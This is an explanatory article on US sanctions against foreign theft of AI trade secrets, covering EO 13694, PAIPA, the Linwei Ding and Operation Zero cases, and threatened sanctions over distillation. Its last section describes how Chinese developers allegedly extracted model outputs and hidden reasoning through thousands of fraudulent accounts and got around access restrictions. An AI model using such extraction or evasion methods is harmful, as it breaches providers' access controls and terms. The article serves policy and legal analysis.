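# Sanctions against foreign theft of AI model weights and trade secrets

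## What the two sanctions authorities allow

Economic sanctions are restrictions that a government places on dealings with named people, companies or countries. The United States has traditionally aimed them at threats such as terrorism and weapons proliferation. Since 2015 it has also been able to use them against foreigners who steal American trade secrets or profit from the theft. Executive Order 13694 (EO 13694), which President Obama signed in April 2015 and later presidents amended, covers serious harm done through computers. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) covers only trade secret theft. The main penalty under both is blocking, which freezes any property the target has within US jurisdiction and bans dealings between the target and "US persons", who include citizens, permanent residents, companies organized under US law and anyone in the country.

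AI developers have several things worth stealing. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without paying to train it. Knowledge of training methods can spare a rival much trial and error, and designs for chips and data centers affect the cost of each training run. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026, took more than two thousand pages of confidential material, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The Polish newspaper Nasz Dziennik reported in *USA* (2026) that some of the material described the architecture of Google's own AI processors.

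The owner of a stolen secret can sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, and prosecutors can bring charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Both require a defendant whom an American court can reach. The law firm Foley & Lardner points out in *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* that these laws offer little help when the ultimate beneficiary is overseas, outside US jurisdiction or in a country where a judgment is hard to enforce. An engineer in California can go to prison while the foreign company that wanted the files continues to operate. Sanctions do not require the target to appear in court, because American banks, investors and suppliers are the ones who must obey them.

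PAIPA uses the definition of "trade secret" in 18 U.S.C. 1839, part of the Economic Espionage Act. Information qualifies if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and if it has economic value because other people do not generally know it and cannot readily work it out by proper means. Technical designs, methods and computer code can all qualify. A 2014 provision on espionage in cyberspace also protects "proprietary information", such as executives' emails and internal financial data, but PAIPA has no such category.

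### Executive Order 13694

The order is based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president freeze property and forbid transactions after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat. In the original order (White House, 2015), President Obama declared such an emergency over malicious cyber-enabled activities from abroad. Section 1(a) defines who can be sanctioned. Most of its current wording dates from January 2025, when President Biden replaced the whole paragraph through EO 14144, reprinted for Congress as the White House's *Taking Additional Steps with Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2025).

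One clause covers the theft itself and lets the Treasury designate (formally name as a target) any foreign person who is responsible for, complicit in or engaged in cyber-enabled activity that causes a misappropriation of intellectual property or confidential business information. The activity must originate abroad or be directed by someone abroad, and its aim must be commercial or competitive advantage or private financial gain. The order defines misappropriation broadly, to include any taking without permission or under false pretenses. "Cyber-enabled" is also broad. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which administers sanctions, said in guidance that it expected the term to cover any act "primarily accomplished through or facilitated by computers or other electronic devices" (OFAC, 2016). The guidance's examples are narrower: unauthorized access, getting past a firewall,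 and tampering with hardware or software in the supply chain. An employee who copies files they are allowed to open for their job fits the definition better than the examples.

A separate clause covers anyone outside the United States who receives or uses the stolen information knowing that it has been "misappropriated", if they do so for gain or are a commercial entity. The theft must have happened by cyber-enabled means, but it need not have started abroad. A foreign company that knowingly receives the information from an insider in California could therefore qualify even if nobody outside the United States planned the copying.

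Another clause covers gaining, or trying to gain, unauthorized access to the computers of a U.S. person or an ally, even if nothing is taken. The order also allows the designation of anyone who has "materially assisted" the activity, or supplied money, technology, goods or services in support of it, whether or not they did so knowingly. It also covers entities that a blocked person owns or controls, people who attempted any of these acts, and the leaders, senior executives and board members of the organizations involved. In March 2025, the U.S. Treasury used the ownership clause to designate the cybersecurity company Shanghai Heiying, whose majority owner, Zhou Shuai, it blocked in the same action.

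Not every theft qualifies for sanctions. In 2015 the misappropriation itself had to be significant, and the activity had to be reasonably likely to result in, or have materially contributed to, "a significant threat" to US national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability. EO 14144 removed "significant" from the theft and receipt clauses, which now require only "a threat". The clause on unauthorized access still includes the word. In *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025), the Congressional Research Service describes the threshold as removed, which is correct for theft but not for a break-in where the intruder takes nothing.

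The other amendments matter less for trade secrets. According to OFAC's summary, EO 13757 of December 2016 added an annex of named targets and made election interference a new ground for sanctions. EO 14144, besides lowering the threshold, replaced "trade secrets" with a wider list of intellectual property and confidential information, and added the clauses on unauthorized access, ransomware and executives. President Trump kept these changes in June 2025. The White House's *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), or EO 14306, changed "any person" to "any foreign person", though the Congressional Research Service could find no case in which the government had used the sanctions order against a domestic person.

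### The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act

PAIPA works through a report. Under the text that the U.S. Congress passed as the *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023), the President must send four congressional committees a list of foreign persons, first within 180 days of January 5, 2023, the date of enactment, and then at least once a year. The list must include any foreign person who, by the President's determination:

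- has "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" significant theft of US persons' trade secrets, if the theft took place on or after January 5, 2023 and poses a significant threat of the kind described in the 2015 order;
- has given significant financial, material or technological support to such a theft, or goods or services in support of it;
- is an entity that someone in either of those groups owns or controls, or that has acted on their behalf; or
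- is the chief executive or a board member of an entity that stole, benefited or gave support.

"Knowingly" includes cases where the person should have known. It is less clear whether the word applies to "benefitted from". The law firm Foley & Lardner warns of risk to companies that benefit "inadvertently", whereas another firm, Steptoe, writes of those who "knowingly benefit". If the word doesn't apply, a company could face sanctions for using a technique that a new employee brought from a previous job, even without any sign that managers knew. Executives can be listed just for holding their post, although the report must assess whether they took part or profited.

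The President "shall" impose at least five of twelve penalties on each listed entity. The heaviest is full blocking. Five others restrict finance: bans on US bank loads to the target above $10 million in any twelve months, on foreign exchange transactions, on bank transfers, and on significant investment in its shares or debt, plus American votes against loans to it from international institutions. The government can also refuse to buy from the target, withhold Export-Import Bank support for exports to it and, if it is a bank, stop using it as a dealer in government debt or a depository for public money. The last three penalties are to place the target on the Commerce Department's Entity List, bar its officers and controlling shareholders from the country, and extend any of the penalties to its top executives.

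This leaves the administration a lot of discretion. Five of the milder penalties would have little effect on a company that has no American lenders, never sells to the US government and does not seek development loans. The IP Commission (2023), a bipartisan group that had long lobbied for such a law, noted this discretion and urged the administration to use full blocking or the Entity List against repeated or egregious violators.

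The two measures the commission named belong to different systems. The Entity List is an export control. CyberScoop reported that one batch of Chinese additions faced extra license requirements on exports, re-exports and transfers of certain technologies. A listed company may struggle to obtain American chips, but it can still hold dollar accounts and raise money from American investors. Blocking also cuts off the money, but it affects a company only to the extent that its property, banking or business is connected to the United States.

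For individuals, the President cannot choose from a list of sanctions and must block their property. They also cannot enter the United States, and any visa they hold can be revoked.

The President may waive PAIPA sanctions in the national interest but must explain the waiver to Congress within 15 days. Authorized intelligence and law enforcement activities are exempt. PAIPA also gives no power over imports of goods, so a company that wants to stop products built with its secrets at the border must go to the International Trade Commission under Section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930. Foley & Lardner estimates that most Section 337 investigations take 16 to 18 months. PAIPA expires on January 5, 2030.

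### How the two compare

| | EO 13694, as amended | PAIPA |
|---|---|---|
| Must the theft be cyber-enabled? | Yes | No, any means of theft counts |
| Are sanctions mandatory? | The Treasury has no duty to designate anyone; blocking follows if it does | Yes, once the President identifies a person, unless the President grants a waiver |
| Who is within reach? | Thieves, knowing recipients, supporters, owned entities, executives, and people who only attempted a theft or break-in | Thieves, beneficiaries, significant supporters, owned entities, chief executives and board members; only for thefts since January 5, 2023 |
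| Which penalties follow? | Blocking and a ban on entry | Entities: at least five of twelve. Individuals: blocking and a visa ban |

Each authority covers cases that the other does not. PAIPA is the safer choice when an employee physically took documents, because it avoids a dispute over whether the theft was cyber-enabled. The order suits cases where the stolen material may not qualify as a trade secret, the threat is real but hard to call significant, or the theft is old.

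PAIPA's "mandatory" penalties depend on the President first determining that someone meets the test. A president who makes no determination has no duty to impose the penalties. When PAIPA became law, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb wrote that statutes of this type involve "considerable discretion and political calculation" and that governments apply them rarely and unpredictably, even when they are worded as commands.

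### From evidence file to listing

A designation often begins with an investigation that had another purpose. In the Ding case, the FBI and the Justice Department built a criminal prosecution, and the sanctions came afterwards. The White House's *Memorandum on Delegation of Functions and Authorities* (2024) divides the work under PAIPA. The State Department identifies the targets, chooses the penalties for entities and can grant waivers. The Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the Secretary of Commerce must provide relevant information at least 90 days before the report is due. The Treasury blocks the property of individuals, and each agency carries out the penalties in its field. Under EO 13694, the Treasury makes the decision itself after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of State.

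A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but the law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Are US Intellectual Property–Based Sanctions Imminent?* (2024), observes that PAIPA sets no criminal standard of proof and that OFAC does not use one in its sanctions decisions. If the target goes to court, the judge will generally ask whether the agency had a reasonable basis in its own record. PAIPA also does not require a conviction, and the facts that must be shown can differ from those in a criminal case. A judge threw out the economic espionage verdicts against Ding for lack of evidence that he had acted for the Chinese government, as Nasz Dziennik reported, but PAIPA does not require such evidence, and State sanctioned Ding's company all the same.

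The government can keep some of the evidence secret. The PAIPA report to Congress can have a classified annex, and in a lawsuit IEEPA allows the government to show classified material to the judge without showing it to the target or the target's lawyers. Targets under Obama's EO 13694 also get no warning. The order's stated reason is that a warning would give them time to move their money.

OFAC then adds the name to a public list. People and companies blocked under EO 13694 appear on the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) List with the tag CYBER2. The October 2026 entries in OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) are instead on the Non-SDN Menu-Based Sanctions List, and each entry lists the penalties chosen: blocking, and bans on large loans, foreign exchange, bank transfers and investment. The four bans add little, since US banks and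 investors already cannot deal with a blocked company. The choice of list matters more in practice, because a bank that screened its customers only against the SDN List would miss companies whose property it must freeze.

Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, blocking also covers any unlisted entity in which blocked persons together own half or more. If two blocked investors each hold 25 percent of a start-up, the start-up's property is blocked too. The rule depends on ownership, so if blocked persons control a company but own less than half of it, the company is not blocked automatically, though OFAC may designate it.

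General licenses soften the effect by letting all US persons carry out a described activity without applying individually, according to OFAC's program page *Sanctions Related to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. OFAC issued two with the October 2026 designations. One carries over the permissions that already existed in the cyber sanctions regulations, and the other gives people time to wind down dealings with the newly blocked entities. Winding down does not necessarily give the target access to money. For example, a license under a different program required any payment to the blocked Prince Holding Group to go into a blocked account (OFAC, *Publication of Transnational Criminal Organizations Sanctions Regulations Web General License 1*, 2026).

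A target that wants to get off the list can petition OFAC under its general procedures (31 C.F.R. 501.807). It may argue that the facts are wrong or that circumstances have changed, and it may offer remedies such as a resignation or a corporate reorganization. OFAC must answer in writing, but the regulation sets no deadline. The target can also sue. Morgan Lewis notes that PAIPA does not bar judicial review of determinations, and that since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. That could help a sanctioned company challenge how the government interprets terms as loose as "significant threat".

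### Why PAIPA went unused for three years

The first report to Congress was due on July 4, 2023, and Morgan Lewis saw no sign that anyone had prepared it. One reason was that PAIPA gives its powers to the President, and no department was responsible for carrying out the law until he delegated them. Biden signed the delegation on July 19, 2024, eighteen months after enactment and two weeks after the second report was due.

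Each report after the first covers "the one-year period preceding the date" on which it is due. Morgan Lewis reads this to mean that the State Department can look back at most one year for thefts, and trade secret cases usually take longer than that. The wording could also mean that only the President's determination has to fall within the year. When Morgan Lewis wrote in October 2024, no regulations or guidance had settled the question, and there was no agreed method for deciding whether a theft had occurred.

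Paperwork is probably only part of the explanation. EO 13694 had none of these defects, yet Steptoe points out that earlier administrations had not typically used that order against trade secret theft either. The State Department did not make the first PAIPA designations until February 24, 2026, nineteen months after the delegation. They targeted a Russian broker of hacking tools, its owner and an affiliated company in the United Arab Emirates.

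## The first two uses of the 2022 law

The State Department used PAIPA twice in 2026. Both times, an employee of an American company had taken the secrets, and US prosecutors had already convicted that employee.

### Operation Zero

Peter Williams, an Australian, was general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the defense contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the US government and its allies. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to two counts of trade secret theft. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole at least eight exploit components (software that uses a flaw in a program to break into a device) and sold them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency.

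On February 24, 2026, the day a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison, the State Department sanctioned the buyer. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) lists three parties sanctioned under PAIPA: Sergey Zelenyuk, a Russian national; his company Matrix LLC, doing business as Operation Zero; and Special Technology Services, an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. The same day, the Treasury sanctioned all three under EO 13694, along with four others in the network, including Zelenyuk's assistant and a second exploit broker.

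Williams's guilty plea was about the strongest evidence the government could have had, because he admitted what he had taken and that he had sold it to a Russian broker. Most of the period in which he was stealing came after PAIPA's cutoff of January 5, 2023, so the date was not much of an obstacle either.

Operation Zero is a Russian broker that pays in cryptocurrency, so it probably kept little money in American banks for the designations to freeze. The ban on dealing with it may matter more, since the broker publicly offered large sums to independent researchers for new exploits. An American who sells Operation Zero an exploit now violates sanctions even if the exploit is the seller's own work rather than stolen.

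Foley & Lardner saw the action as part of a shift in government policy toward treating the theft of strategically important technology as a national security matter as well as a private commercial dispute. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent signaled that the administration wanted to broaden its tools against such theft. The next PAIPA designations, eight months later, concerned AI.

### Linwei Ding's start-up and its investor

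On October 19, 2026, the State Department designated five Chinese entities connected to Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer. Ding himself is not among the five. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) describes the links among them. Ding founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology in 2023. Qiji Chuangtan, a Beijing venture capital firm better known as MiraclePlus, gave Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake. Two of the other three are venture funds that MiraclePlus manages, and one of these funds wholly owns the fifth entity, Zhiyuan Enterprise Management Center.

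The official text says that Ding stole "super intelligence (SI) technology", and Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), a post on a sanctions-tracking site, repeats the phrase. "Super intelligence" here is the Trump administration's name for all AI, not a term for machines more capable than humans. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that an executive order of September 29 directed federal agencies to use the name.

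Most of the dates below come from the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). The date of the final download comes from the trial evidence summarized in the department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

| Date | Copying | Business in China |
|---|---|---|
| May 21, 2022 | Ding starts uploading Google files to a personal cloud account | |
| June 2022 | | Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi, a start-up, offers him the post of chief technology officer |
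| October 29, 2022 to March 25, 2023 | | Ding stays in China and, from December, meets investors for Rongshu |
| May 2, 2023 | The main series of uploads ends, with more than 1,000 files taken | |
| By May 30, 2023 | | Ding has founded Zhisuan and applies to MiraclePlus |
| November 20, 2023 | | He signs over 7 percent of Zhisuan to a MiraclePlus affiliate in return for investment |
| November 24, 2023 | | He pitches Zhisuan at the MiraclePlus investor conference in Beijing |
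| December 2, 2023 | He uploads more files, to a second account, while in China | |
| Later in December 2023 | He downloads the stolen secrets to his own computer | He resigns from Google on December 26 |

Ding had permission to open the files for his job. He pasted their contents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. At first, Google noticed only the uploads of December 2. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and on December 8 he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Meanwhile, a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office door so that he appeared to be in California. Google found the earlier uploads three weeks later, when it searched his network history after learning that he had appeared at the Beijing conference as Zhisuan's chief executive.

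The files described the hardware and software Google uses to train and run its models, including the design of its Tensor Processing Units (its own AI chips), the systems that connect thousands of chips, a custom network card, and the software that divides work among the machines. Some of the chip blueprints were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and to reduce its dependence on Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The seven categories of secrets in the case did not include model weights. Williams's exploits were working software, but someone with Google's documents could not run its Gemini model and would still have to obtain chips, build a data center and train a model of their own.

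### How well the case fits the statute

The State Department says Zhisuan "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" significant theft that took place on or after January 5, 2023, according to *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The main uploads lasted almost a year, and only about the last third, just under four months, came after the cutoff. Ding spent most of those months in China, where Google automatically limited its employees' access to the network, so he may have copied less then. The dates alone don't show how many of the 1,000 files he took after January 5.

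The uploads to the second account and the download to Ding's own computer fit the date more easily, because they took place in December 2023, eleven months after the cutoff. The criminal statute on trade secret theft, 18 U.S.C. 1832, covers unauthorized copying and downloading as well as the first taking. If "theft" in PAIPA is equally broad, the December download would qualify even for files he had first copied in 2022.

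Zhisuan may also have been founded too late to have "engaged in" the main uploads. Ding was already setting up the company in early 2023, but the indictment says only that he had founded it by May 30, four weeks after those uploads ended. The case that Zhisuan benefited is much stronger. It proposed to build a cluster management system, software that assigns work to thousands of chips, and Ding worked with Google's version. A document he sent to a Zhisuan chat group said the company planned to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. At the least, Zhisuan gained investment by advertising its founder's knowledge.

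The State Department sanctioned MiraclePlus on a different ground, finding that its seed money was significant support for the theft. EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) notes that this finding does not establish that MiraclePlus took any of Google's material. PAIPA does not require that. The support clause also omits the word "knowingly", so the government did not have to show that MiraclePlus knew where Ding's ideas came from.

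It is less clear that the money supported a theft. Ding signed the investment agreement more than six months after the main uploads ended, so the investment cannot have paid for or encouraged them. His acceptance into the program, however, may have encouraged what he did in December. The State Department could also argue that paying to exploit stolen secrets is a form of support. PAIPA also covers goods and services provided to benefit significantly from a theft, and an incubator offers services as well as cash.

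The public evidence about what MiraclePlus knew is mixed. Ding still worked at Google when his application claimed experience with the company's internal technology, a claim that would be normal for a former Google engineer. At trial, prosecutors showed that he had told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. But the "replicate and upgrade" document dates from November 29, nine days after MiraclePlus's affiliate got its stake, and it went to a Zhisuan group.

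This matters for other investors because a fund that backs a founder from a rival AI company is often paying for that person's experience, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the founder is relying on experience or stolen documents. After October 2026, a foreign fund with American money or banking has good reason to ask what a founder brought from the old company and to record the answer.

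The remaining three entities are on the list because MiraclePlus owns or controls them. Naming the two funds was probably necessary. Most of the money in a venture firm's fund usually belongs to outside investors, so the 50 percent rule might not have blocked the funds automatically. As a result, investors who may never have heard of Zhisuan now have money in a blocked fund.

Rongshu is not on the list, although it courted Ding while he was uploading files and its chief executive introduced him to investors as chief technology officer in April 2023. Ding's connection with the company began before PAIPA's cutoff, and it may be harder to show that Rongshu gained anything.

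### Penalties and the wind-down

OFAC's entries for the three linked entities list five penalties, the fewest that PAIPA allows. They are blocking, which exempts imports of goods, and bans on large loans, foreign exchange, bank transfers and investment. Blocking makes the four bans nearly redundant, so the State Department met the minimum with close to a single penalty. It did not choose the Entity List, but export controls on chips would have little effect on a fund that buys shares in companies.

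OFAC issued two general licenses with the designations. One of them, General License 2, gives people three months, until 12:01 a.m. Eastern time on January 19, 2027, to wind down dealings with MiraclePlus, the three linked entities and certain companies in which they hold a majority. EconoTimes notes that the license does not cover Ding's company, Zhisuan. Anyone with a Zhisuan contract therefore had to stop dealing with the company at once.

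The effect on MiraclePlus depends on how much it relies on the United States. OFAC lists the two funds' other names as "Miracle Plus RMB Fund I" and "Miracle Plus RMB Fund II", which suggests they raise and invest Chinese yuan. A yuan fund that buys stakes in Chinese start-ups can do much of its work without an American bank, but it would have more trouble with a start-up that also wants American investors. If MiraclePlus's stakes in its other start-ups are as small as the 7 percent that Zhisuan gave up, the designation does not block those start-ups. However, an American who bought out MiraclePlus's shares, or joined a financing round that paid it money, would be dealing with a blocked owner.

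China's commerce ministry replied the next day, ABC News reported. It expressed "firm opposition", called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures". It also said that China's progress in AI came from long-term research and investment and had "nothing to do with the so-called 'stealing of trade secrets.'" The ministry was defending the whole industry, and its claim could be true even if every count against Ding is also true. ABC's story includes no comment from MiraclePlus.

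### The espionage verdicts

The government lost half of its criminal case against Ding two months before the sanctions. On January 29, 2026, after an 11-day trial, a San Francisco jury had found him guilty of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. According to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges*, each category of stolen secrets led to one count of each kind, so both sets of charges concerned the same files. For economic espionage, prosecutors also had to prove that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit a foreign government or a body tied to one.

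Judge Vince Chhabria had earlier refused to dismiss the espionage charges. Courthouse News quotes his ruling that the law does not require a foreign government to "have sponsored or coordinated the trade secret theft". On June 29, Chhabria also denied Ding's request for an acquittal or a new trial, but put off deciding whether the government had proved intent to benefit China, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On August 20, he ruled that the government had not proved that intent and acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts, but he let the theft convictions stand.

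The government had real evidence of intent. Ding's investor slides cited Chinese national policies on AI, and an internal Zhisuan memo described plans to sell services to government agencies and universities. In his application to a talent program sponsored by the Shanghai government, he wrote that his product would help China reach an international level of computing power. Prosecutors also argued that he meant to help two state-controlled entities with a supercomputer and custom chips.

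This evidence is weak partly because of its dates. The slides are from mid-November 2023, and the memo and the application are from December, at least six months after the main uploads ended. They show what Ding wanted to do with his company by then, but they are weaker evidence of what he intended when he copied the files. *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (2026), by the lawyers Christine Adams and Tony Brown, also says that timing and Ding's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent to help a foreign state. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". More generally, a founder seeking money in China has good commercial reasons to praise national policy and to hope for government customers, so such statements do not reliably show that he is acting for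 the state.

PAIPA avoids the problem because it applies even when a private company is the only beneficiary. The State Department therefore based its announcement on the seven theft convictions, IANS reported, and did not need the espionage counts.

However, to reach its theft verdicts, the jury did not have to decide whether the theft was significant enough to qualify under PAIPA. If MiraclePlus challenges its designation, it will probably quote the judge's word "feeble." The government can answer that a clumsy thief may still take valuable secrets, and a court would probably defer somewhat to the State Department on a question of national security.

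Ding received a 12-month sentence, although each theft count carries a maximum of ten years. The Justice Department is appealing to have the espionage verdicts reinstated, ABC News reported, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The sanctions do not depend on the government's appeal. A victory for Ding would not automatically end them either, since PAIPA requires no conviction, but it would give the companies a reason to ask OFAC to lift the sanctions.

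### What the prosecutions supplied

The foreign targets in the two cases differed in how closely they were connected to the theft. Operation Zero bought stolen goods from Williams. Zhisuan belonged to the thief. MiraclePlus had a more remote connection, as an investor in the thief's company, so the argument for sanctioning it depends much more on how broadly one reads the statute.

Even so, in both cases criminal investigators had already established who carried out the theft, which is usually the hardest part of a sanctions case. Williams confessed. In Ding's case, Google had logs of his network activity, and the FBI searched his home and then his cloud accounts, where it found the files. The jury then decided that the files were trade secrets and that Ding had stolen them. The State Department still had to connect each thief to a foreign company, and an investment agreement and a conference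 pitch provided much of the evidence for that.

Almost 34 months passed between Google's discovery of the main uploads and the sanctions on Zhisuan. The sanctions also depended partly on luck, because Google searched Ding's history only after he had presented his company at a conference. If he had not presented, or if the thief had been a hacker abroad whom the FBI could not search, the State Department would have had much less evidence.

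## The threat to sanction Chinese developers for copying model outputs

In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to an existing model (the "teacher"), collects the answers and trains its own "student" model to respond in a similar way. The developer doesn't need an insider to copy files, as Williams and Ding both did at American companies. Many American companies distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. US officials object to what they call malicious or adversarial distillation, in which a company trains on a rival's outputs in violation of the rival's terms of service.

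Stealing weights gives the thief the model itself, while distilling gives a company only text. The company still needs its own model and the chips to train it, and the result may match the original on the subjects the company asked about but fall short elsewhere. Distillation also differs legally from weight theft, because developers of closed models keep the weights to themselves but sell the outputs to millions of customers.

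### The accusations and the evidence

In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of copying Claude's outputs. Anthropic counted more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges with Claude, over 13 million of them by MiniMax, according to *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security. MiniMax and Moonshot mainly wanted Claude's skill at using tools and working as an agent. DeepSeek focused on reasoning and also had Claude grade answers, which it could use to train its own model.

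The same month, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs and found ways around its access restrictions. Google reported similar attempts against its Gemini models. Johnson (2026) reported in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* that Anthropic later accused Alibaba of using 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million interactions in six weeks.

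In April, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy took up the accusations in a memorandum on "industrial-scale" distillation by companies based mainly in China. On July 21, days after Moonshot unveiled its Kimi K3 model, Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened sanctions. SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) quotes him telling Fox Business that if overseas models were stealing from American companies, "we have the ability to sanction them because of this theft". He said the government would first examine the models for signs of theft. The next day Michael Kratsios, who heads the science and technology office, wrote that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. Johnson notes that Kratsios did not explain how the government knew.

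On September 8, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named in February. The agencies wrote that distillation was the "critical core" of the six companies' model development, that the Chinese government likely knew of it, and that Moonshot had used "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3.

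The public has totals, approximate dates, and lists of the models and skills that each company is said to have copied, but not the account records, the questions asked, or any internal document from a Chinese developer showing that it trained on the answers. The totals come from companies that compete with the accused. The agencies may hold much better evidence, and they would have good reasons to keep it secret.

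Some details in the advisory are hard to reconcile. The agencies say that DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 using a list of American models that includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but those came out in August and September 2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 in January of that year. Later updates to V3 may explain part of the list. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. A company that challenged its designation in court would surely point to these problems, though they do not make the main accusation false.

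China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a story in the state-run Global Times. The American agencies also accept distillation as legitimate, and defending it does not answer the charge about false accounts.

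### Are a model's outputs a trade secret?

PAIPA applies only if someone stole a trade secret as 18 U.S.C. 1839 defines it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, favors considering PAIPA sanctions for distillation, but it concedes in its March 2026 memo, *AI Distillation Attacks*, that treating extracted capabilities as a trade secret "would be a novel interpretation".

The definition first requires information, which can be a compilation. A single answer from Claude is information but hardly a secret. IAPS suggests that the model's capabilities might qualify when someone extracts them "in aggregate". This fits the definition awkwardly because a capability is something the model can do, and the information that produces it (the weights) never leaves the provider's control. The model's reasoning is a better candidate, because some providers hide the steps a model works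 through before it answers, or show customers only a summary. The agencies list the extraction of this reasoning among the campaigns' tactics.

The owner must also have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. Anthropic and OpenAI block certain countries, close suspicious accounts and forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs, but these measures mostly control who may use the model and for what purpose. A paying customer can generally publish an answer without breaking any promise of secrecy. Hidden reasoning is much more likely to meet this requirement because the provider withholds it from everyone.

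The information must also have economic value because other people do not know it and cannot readily work it out by proper means. An ordinary answer would be just as useful to the customer if a thousand other people had it. But a collection of millions of well-chosen answers would be worth a lot to a rival developer, and less if every rival already had it. Still, a legitimate customer could build much of the same collection by asking the same questions, so the government would have to argue that this is not "readily" possible at such a scale.

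The statute's definition of "improper means" includes misrepresentation but excludes reverse engineering. Reverse engineering normally means studying a product obtained honestly, such as a chip bought on the open market, so a company that lies about its identity or location to get an account has a weak claim to that exception. The claim is stronger for a customer who opens an account honestly and then breaks the ban on training. That customer has breached a contract, but the only breach the statute lists is of a duty to maintain secrecy.

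False accounts therefore help the government show improper means, but they cannot make an ordinary output a trade secret. The closest precedent may be *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which a company used a bot to copy millions of insurance quotes from a rival's public website. A federal appeals court held that although anyone could look up a single quote, copying so many by bot might misappropriate the database behind them. The comparison is imperfect because enough quotes reproduce part of a database, whereas a student model trained on Claude's answers has different weights from Claude's.

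A PAIPA case would therefore be weak if it relied on ordinary answers, and considerably stronger if it relied on hidden reasoning obtained through false accounts. In either case, PAIPA also requires that the theft be significant and pose a significant threat.

EO 13694 looks like the better fit of the two existing authorities because it is not limited to trade secrets and covers taking under false pretenses. The Treasury could also use the order's clause on unauthorized access, but it would have to show that logging in under a false name counts as unauthorized and that the threat is significant. Just Security similarly says that criminal charges of unauthorized computer access may suit these campaigns better than trade secret charges.

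### Proposals for penalties

In its March memo, IAPS asks the government to "assess the merits" of PAIPA designations for DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and their principals. IAPS notes that PAIPA's support clause could also reach the resellers that supplied the accounts. It also recommends considering the three developers for the Entity List and having the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explore a set of minimum defenses. In October, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported on a bill that would give NIST a similar task.

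Just Security argues for raising the pressure on the three developers in three phases. The Commerce Department would first put them on the Entity List and presume that it will deny any license to export to them. This requires "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a company acts against US national security or foreign policy interests. It does not require deciding what counts as a trade secret. If the copying continued, the President would issue a new order under IEEPA. The order would stop American cloud companies from renting the developers computing power for training, and would block individual engineers, executives and account resellers. In the last phase, the government would fully block the developers themselves. At each phase, it would state what the developers must do to get relief, such as dismantling their networks of false accounts.

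The article rejects PAIPA as a first step because it would largely duplicate this plan on less certain legal ground. It rejects EO 13694 because a new order would send a clearer message and because the existing one allows only blocking, with no milder steps. The lack of milder steps is the stronger reason. The Treasury could send a clear message in a press release, but it can't use EO 13694 to cut a company off from American cloud services without also freezing its bank accounts.

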